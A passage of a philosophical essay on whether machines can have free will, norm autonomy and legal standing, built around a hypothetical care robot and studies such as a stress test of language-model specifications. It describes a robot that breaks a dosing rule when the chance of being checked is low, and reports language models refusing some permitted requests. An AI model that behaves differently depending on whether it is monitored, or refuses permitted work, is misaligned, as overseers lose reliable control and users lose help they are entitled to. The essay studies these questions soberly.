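| His family and community trained him strictly | A machine shaped by training |
| Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | None, since this is the ordinary human case |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him from moment to moment. He then argues that no difference between one case in the table and the next affects whether Plum is responsible. If so, Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either, and neither is anyone else whose actions have causes beyond their control.

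Alfred Mele tells a similar story in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess called Diana knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its exact state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, that will grow into a man who brings it about. The man, Ernie, lives a normal life. He is sane and thinks carefully about what to do, and nobody interferes with him again. When he does what Diana wanted, does he do it freely?

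Some philosophers accept that he does. In a 2008 reply to Pereboom, Michael McKenna called this the hard-line response and argued that we should start from the other end of the series of cases, with the ordinary person. We think that ordinary people who deliberate and respond to reasons are free. If Plum really has all the same abilities, he is free too, however strangely he got them. This implies that even the Plum whom neuroscientists manipulate all day is free, which many people find impossible to believe. It is easier to believe that Ernie is free, because nobody has interfered with him since conception.

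The alternative is a soft-line response, which adds a condition about the agent's past. Mele had already given a reason to add such a condition in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his example, Ann is a philosopher who, by her own choice, cares about work above everything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests until their dean, who wants more publications, has her brainwashed overnight into sharing Ann's values. The next morning the two want the same things and reason in the same way. It is still tempting to say that Ann's hard work is autonomous and Beth's isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to decide what to value.

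In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's view to robots. They say one can argue from it that a robot's history as a product of engineering would undermine its autonomy, and so its responsibility, even if the robot had every capacity that moral agency usually requires.

The programming objection needs a condition about an agent's history, because only a difference in history could make humans free and equally capable machines unfree. If Pereboom is right, humans are no freer than machines. If the hard-line response is right, a machine with the right abilities could be as free as a human.

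Such a condition is hard to state. Other people overrode Beth's own values, but a newly built robot has no earlier values to override, so in this respect it is more like a newborn baby than like Beth. Another possible condition is that nobody designed the agent's values on purpose. That would exclude the robot, but it would also exclude Ernie while admitting an exact twin who grew from an egg that no one had designed. The two men would have the same abilities and might live the same lives, so it is difficult to see why Diana's purpose, which Ernie never knew about, should make him less free.

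Courts give the soft-line response only limited support. In 1976, an American jury convicted Patricia Hearst of bank robbery, although her lawyers argued that her kidnappers had coerced and brainwashed her. One jury's verdict proves little about freedom, and the jurors may not have believed the defence. But judges don't generally acquit a man because criminals brought him up to steal, though they may give him a lighter sentence. They mainly consider his condition when he stole. By that standard, having a maker would not count against the robot, but being under someone's control when it acted would.

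### What training changes

Ted wrote his robot's rules, but nobody writes the rules that a language model learns in training. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described the programmer of a learning machine as a creator of "software organisms" who doesn't know their exact code and can't check it for errors. Popa reports that Matthias also thought a learning machine's surroundings would come to determine its behaviour more than its initial state did.

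*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* answers that if a machine developed by reward and punishment, or by a directed kind of evolution, its agency derives from whoever did the rewarding, punishing or directing. If it does something that surprises its designer, the credit still goes to the designer.

The answer about reward would also apply to children, because parents reward and punish them. Yet a girl whose parents praised her for telling the truth doesn't borrow their agency whenever she admits to something. The point about surprise is better, because a roulette wheel surprises its maker and is not an agent. Being predictable doesn't make someone unfree, either. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still chooses his drink. So if training brings a machine closer to agency, it isn't by making the machine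 harder to predict.

A more promising idea is that training gives a machine control. Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that agency requires learning because it presupposes control, which a system acquires by learning. A care robot that has practised lifting many different people can adjust its grip when the next patient is heavier or starts to slip. This seems a reasonable account of where such skills usually come from. But if a factory copied the trained robot's software into a new body of the same design, the copy would have the same skill without any practice. Räz could reply that the learning took place in the original, but the copy can control the lift because of the skill it has now.

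Training may make the worry about history worse. Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the later stages change a model that can already discuss what is right and weigh considerations. Suppose a model tends to put a patient's wishes first, and its developers then train it to put the hospital's costs first, without giving it any reason to change. This seems similar to what the dean did to Beth. The comparison fails if the model has nothing that deserves to be called values, but in that case the model was not a candidate for freedom either.

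Developers can also keep retraining a machine after they sell it. A father's influence over his son weakens as the son grows up, whereas a company may be able to change a robot's priorities overnight for as long as the robot exists. The more often the company does this, the more the robot resembles Wolf's android. A robot the company has left alone for ten years is more like Ernie, even if it began with the same code as the robot that was often retrained.

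### List's three conditions

List thinks that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people suppose. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities, so there are different things it could do.
3. It has causal control, which means that its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

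He applies the same conditions to humans and animals. Consciousness isn't one of them, because he thinks of free will as something others can describe from the outside.

Causal control is the easiest of these to test. When I raise my arm to vote yes, my intention makes the difference if I wouldn't have raised my arm without it, and would still have raised my arm with it in similar circumstances. Testers run this kind of test when they repeat the robot's lunchtime round with the patient awake. List adds that a machine has causal control if its goals and representations sometimes explain what it does better than the details of its algorithm do.

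To find out whether a system meets all three conditions, List asks whether we need to see it as a choosing agent to explain what it does. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but for List a successful explanation is only evidence of agency. He compares such an explanation to a driving licence, which indicates that its owner can drive, though having a licence isn't the same as being able to drive. Since evidence can mislead, his view fits the case of the nurse with the remote control better than Dennett's does.

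List argues that this kind of explanation presupposes alternative possibilities. When political scientists explain a vote by the voter's preferences, they assume that she could choose between parties. An example from John Locke gives some reason to doubt this. A man wakes up in a room with someone he has been longing to see. He doesn't know that the door is locked, and he gladly stays. We can explain his staying by his preferences, although he couldn't have left. List could reply that the man was at least free to try the door. Still, the example shows that an explanation may need only the options that the agent *thinks* it has.

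List notes that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey thought free will compatible with determinism, but he insists that free will requires alternative possibilities, so he has to explain how a machine with deterministic code can have them. He argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. For example, a robot might have four exact internal states and code that always takes state 1 to state 3 and state 2 to state 4. If we describe the robot by its aims, states 1 and 2 are both "choosing whom to visit", state 3 is "going to Mr Hall" and state 4 is "going to Mrs Reid". At this level, choosing can lead to either visit, even though the code allows only one next state from each exact state. List thinks this is the level that matters for free will, in humans as well as machines.

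A libertarian will say that the robot in state 1 could only have gone to Mr Hall, and that leaving out details doesn't give it a choice. A rough enough description of a roulette wheel makes its next number seem open, too. List can answer that the wheel isn't an agent, so its open possibilities aren't choices. This won't satisfy anyone who wanted the future itself to be open, but List's account does give the pragmatist the sense of "could have done otherwise" she needs, one that people can meet whether or not their brains are deterministic.

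List doesn't think that a thermostat or a chess computer has free will. The chess computer seems to consider its legal moves and choose the best, but he says that talk of choice adds nothing, since we can describe the computer equally well as a system that passes from each position to the next by a fixed rule. This argument is less convincing for chess than for the thermostat, because the fixed rule is to make whichever move scores highest, and he concedes in a footnote that a rule stated in this way may still have the form of a choice.

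He leaves open whether any current AI system has free will. He thinks there are good reasons to see many of them as agents, but language models give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which counts against their having stable beliefs. Following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he treats whether they have such beliefs as largely an empirical question, since a system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs because they help it predict. Frank Martela goes further and argues that agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will.

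List's test for advanced systems is that we may attribute free will to a machine if it is so complex that explaining it without intentions is practically infeasible. But what is feasible depends partly on how much we know. If researchers learnt to explain a language model's behaviour in detail without mentioning goals, it would be strange to say that the model had then lost its free will. Because List treats explanation as evidence, he can say instead that we had been wrong to attribute free will to it. His test therefore supports only a provisional judgement about systems we don't yet understand.

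Sven Nyholm objects that robots don't act independently, because humans start, supervise and manage what they do. But the porter also often waits for someone to send him on an errand. List replies that a system may be an agent only while it is carrying out a task, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant until it wakes. He also imagines a drone that patrols a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined beforehand.

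Meeting List's conditions for free will would not be enough to make a machine answerable in court. He thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, since great apes probably have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A defendant must be able to understand that there was a rule against what he did, which an ape cannot do.

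## Acting on norms of one's own

A care robot, unlike an ape, is built with many rules about doses, locked drawers and how fast it may move near a bed. Whether it has norm autonomy depends on what it can do with those rules.

Computer scientists have studied this since the 1990s in a field called normative multi-agent systems. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines the field as the overlap between research on systems of norms and research on programs that interact with one another. A norm in this field is a rule about what someone ought to do, such as a law or a hospital's house rule. Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum asked when a program with goals of its own would accept a norm. Harko Verhagen ranked the autonomy of a system that chooses its own goals above that of one that only chooses how to reach a goal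 someone gave it. He ranked highest the autonomy of a system that chooses the norms by which it judges which goals are legitimate.

### Four robots and a refused pill

Suppose a nurse tells the care robot to give Mrs Reid her medicine at eight o'clock, but when the time comes, Mrs Reid says no. The robot's response depends on how it handles rules, and there are at least four possibilities.

The simplest robot conforms to the rule because its program contains no other behaviour. When the clock reaches eight, it opens the drawer, takes out the pill and holds it out. No part of the robot represents the rule as something it ought to follow but might not. If Mrs Reid refuses the pill, the robot keeps holding it out until a timer stops it, unless a programmer planned for refusals. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) calls such systems norm-unaware. Other people can still regiment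 them, for example by fitting a drawer that stays locked until eight.

A second robot represents the rule: who must do what, by when, and what follows if they don't. It can therefore compare keeping the rule with breaking it. According to *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), researchers generally agree that in open systems, where programs of different kinds meet, a program may break a norm if paying the price leaves it better off. In the simplest version, it breaks the norm when

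B > p × F,

where B is what it gains by breaking the norm, p is the chance that someone notices and F is the penalty. Say that waiting at the bedside until Mrs Reid gives in would make the robot late for other patients, so leaving saves it 3 points. A missed dose costs it 5 points if a nurse checks the record. If nurses check 40% of records, the expected penalty is 2, and the robot leaves. If they check every record, the penalty is 5, and it stays and keeps asking. This robot can break a rule, but Mrs Reid's refusal enters its calculation only as a delay.

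Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, complains that treating norms only as limits on what people may do misses half of their purpose, which is to give people goals they didn't have before. Once the robot has the rule about eight o'clock, for example, it should fetch a glass of water at five to eight.

A third robot weighs norms that conflict. Besides the rule about eight o'clock, it has a rule that patients may refuse treatment, and it can't satisfy both by handing over the pill. Weighing the rules means letting the answer depend on what is at stake, which a fixed ranking that always put refusals first would not do. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim 2019) discusses a nursing-home robot instructed to tell the staff when a patient refuses her medicine. The patient doesn't want them told. Hooker and Kim think the robot may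 tell them anyway, because her secrecy is only a wish and the report doesn't interfere with anything she has decided to do. The case changes if she will become disoriented without the medicine, the staff keep disoriented patients indoors, and she has a coherent plan to go out despite the risk. Reporting her would then interfere with her plan, so the robot may do it only if she gave informed consent to such reports when she moved in.

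To get this right, the robot has to find out what the medicine is for, what the staff will do with the report and what the patient agreed to. Hooker and Kim would write these facts into a longer if-then rule. Another designer might give each consideration a numerical weight. Either method works as long as the decision changes with the relevant facts.

A fourth robot can also adopt or reject a norm for reasons. It stores the purpose of each rule, and the purpose of the eight o'clock rule is to keep doses twelve hours apart. Mrs Reid explains that the pill makes her sick on an empty stomach and that breakfast comes at half past eight. The robot works out that giving the pill at half past eight, morning and evening, would keep the same interval, and proposes this to the nurse. If a manager told it to crush refused pills into the porridge, it would decline, because patients have no real right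 to refuse pills if staff can hide them in food. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* calls such systems value-aware, because they help make and revise norms by reasoning about the values those norms support.

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum held that a program accepts a norm only if doing so serves a goal it already has, so a robot can't adopt its most basic goals in the same way, and neither can a person. For example, a nurse who accepts the dosing rule because she cares about her patients may have no further reason for caring about them.

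Testers could tell the four robots apart by changing the situation:

| What the testers change | The simplest robot that should respond |
|---|---|
| Nurses start to check every record of a missed dose | One that represents the rule and its penalty |
| The pill prevents seizures instead of supplying a vitamin, with the penalty unchanged | One that weighs norms |
| Breakfast moves to eight, so the pill no longer makes Mrs Reid sick | One that adopts and rejects norms for reasons |

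After the last change, the fourth robot should recognise that its reason for the later time no longer holds. It should also suggest the later time, unprompted, for another patient with the same problem. The robot that only conforms behaves the same way after every change. As with other tests of behaviour, the changes should be ones the programmer didn't foresee.

### What a broken rule shows

If the pill is still in the drawer at five past eight, the robot has broken the rule, though not necessarily by its own decision. It may not have known that the dose was due, because its clock was slow or the nurse's instruction never arrived. The drawer may have jammed. Or the robot may have known the rule, been able to follow it, and given more weight to Mrs Reid's refusal. Only in this last case has it shown any autonomy over norms.

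Testers can separate these explanations by removing the possible causes one at a time. They can set the clock, then free the drawer, then ask Mrs Reid to accept the pill, and see which change gets the pill delivered. They should also check that the robot had a way to comply, since two of its rules may conflict, so that anything it does breaks one.

Obedience is also poor evidence of a lack of autonomy. A nurse who has thought about a dosing rule and agrees with it will follow it every day, and so will a pill dispenser on a timer. They differ in what they would do if the rule stopped making sense.

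### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made this kind of difference central to their theory of moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their account, a person has the control that responsibility requires when her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. By a mechanism they mean the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It is moderately responsive to reasons if it meets two conditions:

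- **Regular receptivity:** across a range of possible situations, it would recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise in a pattern that others can understand, and some of these reasons are moral ones.
- **Weak reactivity:** in at least one possible situation where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, it would lead her to do otherwise for that reason.

They require less reactivity because people often fail to do what they know they should. A tired nurse who skips washing his hands may understand why he should wash them. If he would have washed them on learning that the next patient had a dangerous infection, he can respond to reasons, and he is responsible for not washing his hands.

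The robot that compares penalties recognises some reasons, but no moral ones. The robot that weighs Mrs Reid's refusal against the risk to her health comes much closer, at least with medicines. It would lack the understandable pattern if it reported refused heart tablets but ignored refused insulin, and nobody could see why.

Hooker (2018) argues that behaviour is an action if it can be explained both by causes, such as circuits or brain cells, and by reasons that the agent can give for it. His example is a household robot that has left the dishes unwashed. Asked why, it says that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to stay away from water until it has a rustproof coating. If its owner can routinely talk to it like this, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program and could predict everything it does.

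Hooker then asks whether a robot's owner *must* regard it as an agent. He thinks she must if she chooses to deal with it as she would with an agent and is rational in explaining its behaviour by its reasons. This conclusion is weaker than the pragmatist wants, because it doesn't apply to an owner who never talks to her robot. Hooker sees the danger in leaving this to choice, since people have refused to regard humans of other races and religions as moral agents. He mentions Alan Gewirth's argument that such a refusal is irrational, but he isn't certain that it holds beyond humans. A defender of the parity argument would say that the owner's decision not to talk to her robot has no bearing on whether it is an agent.

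The robot's explanation about rust also needs checking. If it still leaves the dishes after the mechanic has coated its joints, the rust wasn't its reason. Hooker and Kim also insist that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. The robot must produce reasons that others can examine, and these must be general enough to be its real reasons. Hooker and Kim imagine a designer who wants a self-driving ambulance to use its siren in non-emergencies to save time. He writes a separate instruction for each route and each hour of the day, so that any one instruction would apply too rarely to affect other drivers. But the real reason behind all of them is to transport patients faster, and if every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would learn to ignore sirens.

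Hooker and Kim use a style of argument that comes from Immanuel Kant to conclude that a truly autonomous machine can't be unethical. They argue that someone who lies because it is convenient has to accept that reason for everyone. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop working. The liar's reasons are therefore incoherent and can't explain what he did, so he hasn't really acted.

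This is hard to accept. A fraudster who tells a pensioner that he works for her bank wants her savings, and that explains his lie well, whatever would happen if everybody did the same. A court that convicts him assumes that he acted. The pragmatist can agree with Hooker that actions are explained by reasons, and still think that a robot able to adopt its own norms might adopt bad ones.

### Autonomy without the free-will dispute

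In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, Tollon thinks the word "autonomy" does more harm than good in debates about machines. He is answering Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who distinguish an engineering sense of the word (operating independently of human control) from a moral sense (choosing freely how to act) and reserve the moral sense for humans. Tollon objects that Johnson's version of the moral sense presupposes a libertarian view of free will, which many philosophers reject. We would have to settle the dispute over free will, which may never end, before we could decide whether a machine was autonomous in this sense.

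This is a good objection to Johnson, but it doesn't apply to the four robots. Each ability consists in what a robot would do if the facts, penalties or arguments were different, and testers can investigate that whether or not the world is deterministic. Fischer and Ravizza designed their conditions to be compatible with determinism for much the same reason. Tollon leaves room for this reply by mentioning more naturalistic accounts, such as autonomy as the ability to govern oneself, but he doesn't develop one.

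Norm autonomy also comes in degrees and can vary by topic. The care robot might weigh norms about medicine but merely conform to a rule about fire doors.

Tollon doubts the engineering sense too. Developers prepare a system, run it, find an error and take it back for repair, so whatever intelligence the system has comes from people and machine together. This is true, but it matters less for a system's norms, because independence from people is separate from autonomy over norms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out five levels and argues that developers can choose the level at which a system operates without changing its capabilities. A thermostat can run untouched for ten years with no autonomy over norms, and a robot that could revise its own rules might have to ask a nurse before giving every dose.

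### Can a designer's norm become the robot's own?

A critic may accept that the fourth robot revises its rules for reasons and still say that the values behind its revisions belong to its designers. The cases of manipulated and designed people gave no clear reason to think that an engineered origin settles whose values they are. But they didn't show what it takes for a norm from someone else to become one's own.

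Social scientists call it "internalisation" when someone who kept a norm to gain rewards or avoid punishment comes to keep it as an end in itself. A student nurse washes her hands because her supervisor is watching. Years later she washes them on an empty ward, and it irritates her when a doctor doesn't. To look for something similar in the robot, testers could remove every penalty from its program and see whether it still respected refusals, but the robot that only conforms would also pass, because it never had any penalties to remove. A better sign is that the robot both keeps the norm without enforcement and would amend it if it no longer served its purpose.

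Hooker thinks designers can decide in advance which reasons a machine will act on without compromising its autonomy, since nature and society also determine ours. He is right that we don't choose where our first norms come from. But people can usually come to question some of the norms they grew up with. If designers fixed a robot's reasons so firmly that no argument or experience could change them, it might weigh its norms well, but it couldn't reject any, and it would be odd to call them its own.

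Fischer and Ravizza also require a person to take responsibility for a mechanism before it counts as her own. She has to see herself as the source of what she does, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for it, and base these beliefs on evidence. Children learn to do this as adults begin to treat them as responsible. A robot could probably represent itself as the source of a missed dose, but it is much less clear what would count as its accepting blame, beyond recording that someone had blamed it.

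### How language models handle conflicting rules

Some developers train language models using a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. The many principles in these documents sometimes conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

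The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the result if six models score 6 and six score 3. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement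 across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which was the only detailed one available to the public at the time. Three language models acted as judges, and the majority decided. These were the results for samples of 1,000 requests:

| Requests | All five answers passed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
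| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

An answer failed if the judges found that it broke the specification or that its compliance was unclear. When all five models failed, the fault was often in the specification, which instructs models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information. If a request could come from a genuine researcher or from someone planning harm, a model may break one of these principles whether it helps or refuses. When no answer would comply with both, failure is not evidence of norm autonomy.

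Other failures are harder to interpret. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although, under the specification, they should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. We can't tell from the refusals whether the models gave more weight to the specification's principles about accuracy or had learnt to refuse whenever someone attacks vaccines.

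Even the judges differed about what the rules required. Any two agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a model planned a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge passed the plan because nothing in it was false, while another failed it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate.

The study found consistent differences between developers' models. Claude models more often prioritized ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini more often prioritized emotional depth and OpenAI's models efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these leanings could come from the original training text, later training or each developer's specification. Their results show that models settle conflicts in characteristic ways, but a fixed leaning would produce the same pattern. To show that a model weighs competing values, testers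 would have to give it the same conflict and vary the facts.

One of the study's examples would suit such a test. A grieving user asked for a letter in her dead father's voice, and three Claude models declined because it might blur boundaries during her grief. Testers could add to one version of the request that her grief counsellor had recommended the exercise, and to another that she was writing on a Tuesday. A model that weighs the norms should become more willing to help only in the first version. Testers need the irrelevant version, and should repeat the comparison in several settings, because models' preferences can shift with format and setting.

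## Agency as a standing granted by social and legal practice

Some philosophers and legal theorists think that agency is a standing people grant one another, much as a club admits members. Examining someone's body wouldn't reveal that she belongs to a club. Likewise, on this view, no one could discover whether a machine is an agent by changing one fact at a time to see whether it weighs its norms.

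Tollon defends a view of this kind in *Artificial Systems*. He holds that agency is something we ascribe, not something "out there" in the world, and that when we ask whether something is an agent, we want to know whether it is responsible for what it did. He would therefore replace the search for metaphysical criteria with practical questions about how machines should fit into our lives and why it matters to us whether they are agents.

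Tying agency so closely to responsibility makes it hard to count the dog in the flowerbed as an agent, since the dog isn't responsible for its digging. But people ascribe the digging to the dog as readily as they ascribe a theft to a thief, so agency could still be something people ascribe even if it doesn't require responsibility.

### What ascribing an action involves

The best evidence for the ascriptive view comes from omissions, where it is hard to find any act at all without a rule about who has to do what. Suppose a father and his neighbour each sit in their own kitchens all day, and neither feeds the father's baby. They behave the same way, yet we say that the father starved his child and the neighbour did nothing, because a rule requires the father to feed the baby.

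Lawyers have extended the view to machines with an argument like this:

1. Nobody finds responsibility in the world in the way a walker finds a pond. People attribute it, on the basis of facts they can observe.
2. People can attribute it to anything, and have attributed it to gods, animals and companies.
3. So nothing in the nature of responsibility reserves it for humans.
4. Whether to attribute it to machines therefore depends on whether doing so would be desirable.

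Premise 1 is right about liability but doubtful about action. A jury's verdict makes a man a convicted thief, but it doesn't make it true that he took the money. Being liable to pay damages is like being convicted, since it exists only because of a practice. Acting may be more like taking the money. The example of the starving baby shows that *some* acts depend on rules, but a porter who steers his trolley round a wet patch would be doing so even if there were no rules about trolleys.

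### Whether anyone deserves to be liable

One objection to the argument is that people sometimes deserve punishment for the harm they do, because they could have avoided it, while machines never deserve punishment. Defenders reply that the ability to have avoided harm is itself something we attribute.

Suppose a woman drives into the car in front while her children are quarrelling in the back seat. If we hold fixed the laws of nature and every fact about her and the road, then either the crash was the only possible outcome or it was partly a matter of chance. Neither gives us a reason to say that she deserves to pay. A court instead counts her competence as a driver, ignores the quarrel, and concludes that she could have braked. But in choosing what to ignore, the court has already decided to treat her as responsible, so it can't use her ability to brake as an independent reason for doing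 so.

If this is right, only the effects of liability can justify it. People who know that they may have to pay tend to take more care, others learn from their example, and victims get some satisfaction. If a machine could register the risk of liability and adjust its behaviour, we would have one of the same reasons to hold it liable as we have for people. Holding a simpler machine liable could work only by making its programmer more careful. The argument leaves open whether suing programmers or users would work better, and whether the answer varies from one system to the next.

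The argument is weakest in its step about ignoring facts. A wine glass in a padded box is fragile, even though it would survive a fall, because the word "fragile" ignores the padding. Our deciding what the word ignores doesn't mean we decided whether this glass is fragile. Similarly, if a man who has never driven took the woman's seat, with the same children behind him, there would be a real difference between what he and the woman could do. Courts rely on that difference, and it can justify treating the two people differently. So it makes sense to ask whether a machine has the relevant abilities before asking whether it would be useful to sue it. The argument works better against people who demand freedom from all prior causes, which courts don't require of anyone.

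### Asking who should take part

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) found that writers on the subject used "moral agency" in so many ways that many of their disagreements were only apparent. They recommend asking how far artifacts should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking what moral agency requires. They think this discussion could proceed without the term "moral agent".

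On the ward, this would break one large question into several small ones. May a nurse hand over a night shift to the care robot? If it refuses a patient a second sleeping pill, must a doctor who disagrees give a written reason? Should a complaint about a missed dose go to the robot, the ward or the manufacturer? The answers could differ and could change. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that a very advanced learning machine might gain responsibility gradually, as a child does. How much responsibility to give it would depend on the value of its work, the harm it might do and the effects on how people treat one another.

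This approach also faces what Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. If a learning machine does harm that its makers could not have predicted, it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. Some writers would close the gap by having people agree in advance to take responsibility for what the machine does. Behdadi and Munthe see a difficulty for anyone who thinks that blame should go to those who deserve it. If I offer to take the blame for your theft, you still deserve it. Likewise, if the machine were a moral agent that deserved blame, a volunteer could not take away its share.

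We cannot hold someone responsible just because it is useful to do so. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we would otherwise have to blame infants when it served some social purpose.

They also describe a demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep every machine out of our moral practices may exclude some humans too, and loosening it to include every human may let in machines that don't belong. A requirement to give reasons on request, for example, would admit a language model and exclude a man with severe dementia. One way to ease the problem is to say that we keep the man in our moral community because of what we owe him, whether or not he can still answer for what he does, and that a machine would need some other claim to membership.

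Behdadi and Munthe's proposal is a good way to run a hospital, but it doesn't make the earlier tests unnecessary. A head nurse deciding whether to hand the night shift to a robot has to know whether it notices when a patient's condition changes and whether the reasons it gives are its real ones. Behdadi and Munthe accept that the earlier considerations can still count, as reasons for or against including a machine in a practice.

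### Agency as impact

The most revisionary version of the view defines an agent as anything that makes a difference to the activities of the people who ascribe agency, regardless of its inner capacities. This definition is meant to help govern technology, not to capture what "agent" ordinarily means.

Two doctors look at the same ultrasound image. One bases her diagnosis on it and the other ignores it. On this definition, the ultrasound machine is an agent in the first case but not in the second, although it did the same thing in both. A die is also an agent when someone rolls it to decide what to wear. An alien hermit who thinks deep thoughts on a distant planet is not an agent, because nothing he does affects us.

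The definition allows degrees, since one thing can have more impact than another, and it lists six ways to have an impact: setting goals, sensing, evaluating information, acting, designing and regulating. In a missile defence unit, the radar affects what its operator believes, the operator affects what the commander decides, and the people who designed the radar and wrote the rules of engagement affect all three. An investigator could use such a list to trace what went wrong.

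This definition fails as an account of agency in the human sense. If a company ignores a technician's warnings, the definition makes her less of an agent there than she would be at a company that listens, even if she gives the same warnings for the same reasons. It also removes the distinction that the word "agent" was meant to mark, between something that acts and something through which others act. When a woman opens a window, the window could also count as an agent if the draught made someone fetch a jumper.

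In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) recognises the influence of artifacts without calling them agents. He calls anything that helps to determine a moral outcome a "moral factor". A police officer and a speed bump near a school are both moral factors because they can make drivers slow down, and both are intentional ones because somebody put them there for that purpose. A pothole that slows the traffic is an accidental moral factor. To judge whether security cameras respect people's privacy, Brey would examine the software, the operators' training, the rules they follow and who can enter the monitoring room. He assigns responsibility for the result only to humans.

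Brey agrees that we should judge concepts by their usefulness, and he argues on those grounds against calling artifacts agents. We can reason with a police officer, appeal to his conscience or persuade him to let an ambulance through, whereas all we can do with a speed bump is dig it up. Calling both agents would hide this difference and make it harder to see why we praise and blame people.

Brey's argument is convincing for speed bumps, ultrasound machines and dice. It is less convincing for the care robot that proposed a later time for Mrs Reid's pill once she had explained her refusal, because she changed what it did by giving it a reason. Brey allows that some future robots might be capable of moral deliberation, though he expects them to lack other important features of human agents.

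### The corporate comparison

Corporations are the usual precedent for granting standing to something that isn't human. They can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In an 1819 American case, Justice Joseph Story described the law as first bringing a corporation into existence and then clothing it with liberties and property.

Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues that machines could qualify for similar standing. She relies largely on the account of group agents by Christian List and Philip Pettit, and sets four conditions:

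- **Rationality:** we can make sense of what it does as an attempt to bring the world into line with its aims.
- **Interaction:** it deals with other agents, and what it does affects them.
- **Responsibility:** it faces choices that matter morally, can judge them as such and has control over what it does.
- **Personhood:** it can take part in a system of mutual obligations, knowing what others expect of it and what it may expect of them.

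Laukyte argues that if corporations have rights because they meet these conditions, it would be inconsistent to refuse similar rights to a machine that also met them. A corporation isn't human either, so not being human can't be the obstacle. This is the parity argument with a company in place of the porter.

She proposes giving each machine "enabling rights" suited to what it can do, with matching duties, rather than every right that companies have. A machine able to keep its side of a bargain might have the right to make contracts and the duty to perform them, but this wouldn't imply that it had any other rights.

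The comparison between companies and machines is weakest on moral judgment. A company whose drug is poisoning people can judge that it should withdraw the drug, because its directors understand what poisoning is. Laukyte concedes that a machine has no members whose understanding it could use in this way. She replies that robots might learn to act rightly by observing people, and that nothing about their programming rules out moral reasoning in the future. That may be so, but a machine would then have to make moral judgments by its own abilities, and the corporate precedent doesn't help show that it can.

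List and Pettit think we should grant rights to groups, such as companies, only insofar as this benefits human beings. Laukyte finds this too narrow. She would ask what sort of society we would create by including artificial agents, and whether we would want to live in it. Even on her broader test, meeting the four conditions is not enough to settle which rights a machine should have.

### What a machine would need in order to answer

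Suppose the care robot drops Mrs Reid while helping her out of bed and breaks her hip, and the law allows her to sue the robot. Whether suing helps her depends on several things that exist for a company but not yet for the robot.

A robot would need assets to compensate anyone it injured. If a patient's treatment and care cost £60,000 and the owner has put £10,000 in the robot's account, she is left £50,000 short, where a claim against the hospital might have covered everything. Legislators could require insurance, but the insurer would then pay, as it would if the hospital had insured itself, and it is hard to see what the robot's own standing would add.

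A court would also need a sanction that works. A fine can influence a robot that takes penalties into account, but not one that merely conforms. Retraining would change the behaviour of either robot, but repairing a thermostat also changes its behaviour, and nobody regards that as punishment. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whose view Behdadi and Munthe discuss, accept this and would censure or modify a machine that does evil, without blaming it.

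A court must also decide whom to sanction. If the same software runs in 1,000 robots, the court has to decide whether the individual robot dropped Mrs Reid or the program running in all of them did. The law identifies companies through a public register, and robots would need something similar.

Finally, somebody has to be able to answer for what was done. A company sends a director, who can explain what went wrong, face questions and commit to changes. The robot could produce its records and give its reasons, and testers could check those reasons by repeating the lift with different patients. Timaite and Castelle point out in *Agents without Agency* that a language model can easily be made to explain an earlier output, but that it is doubtful how the explanation relates to what produced that output.

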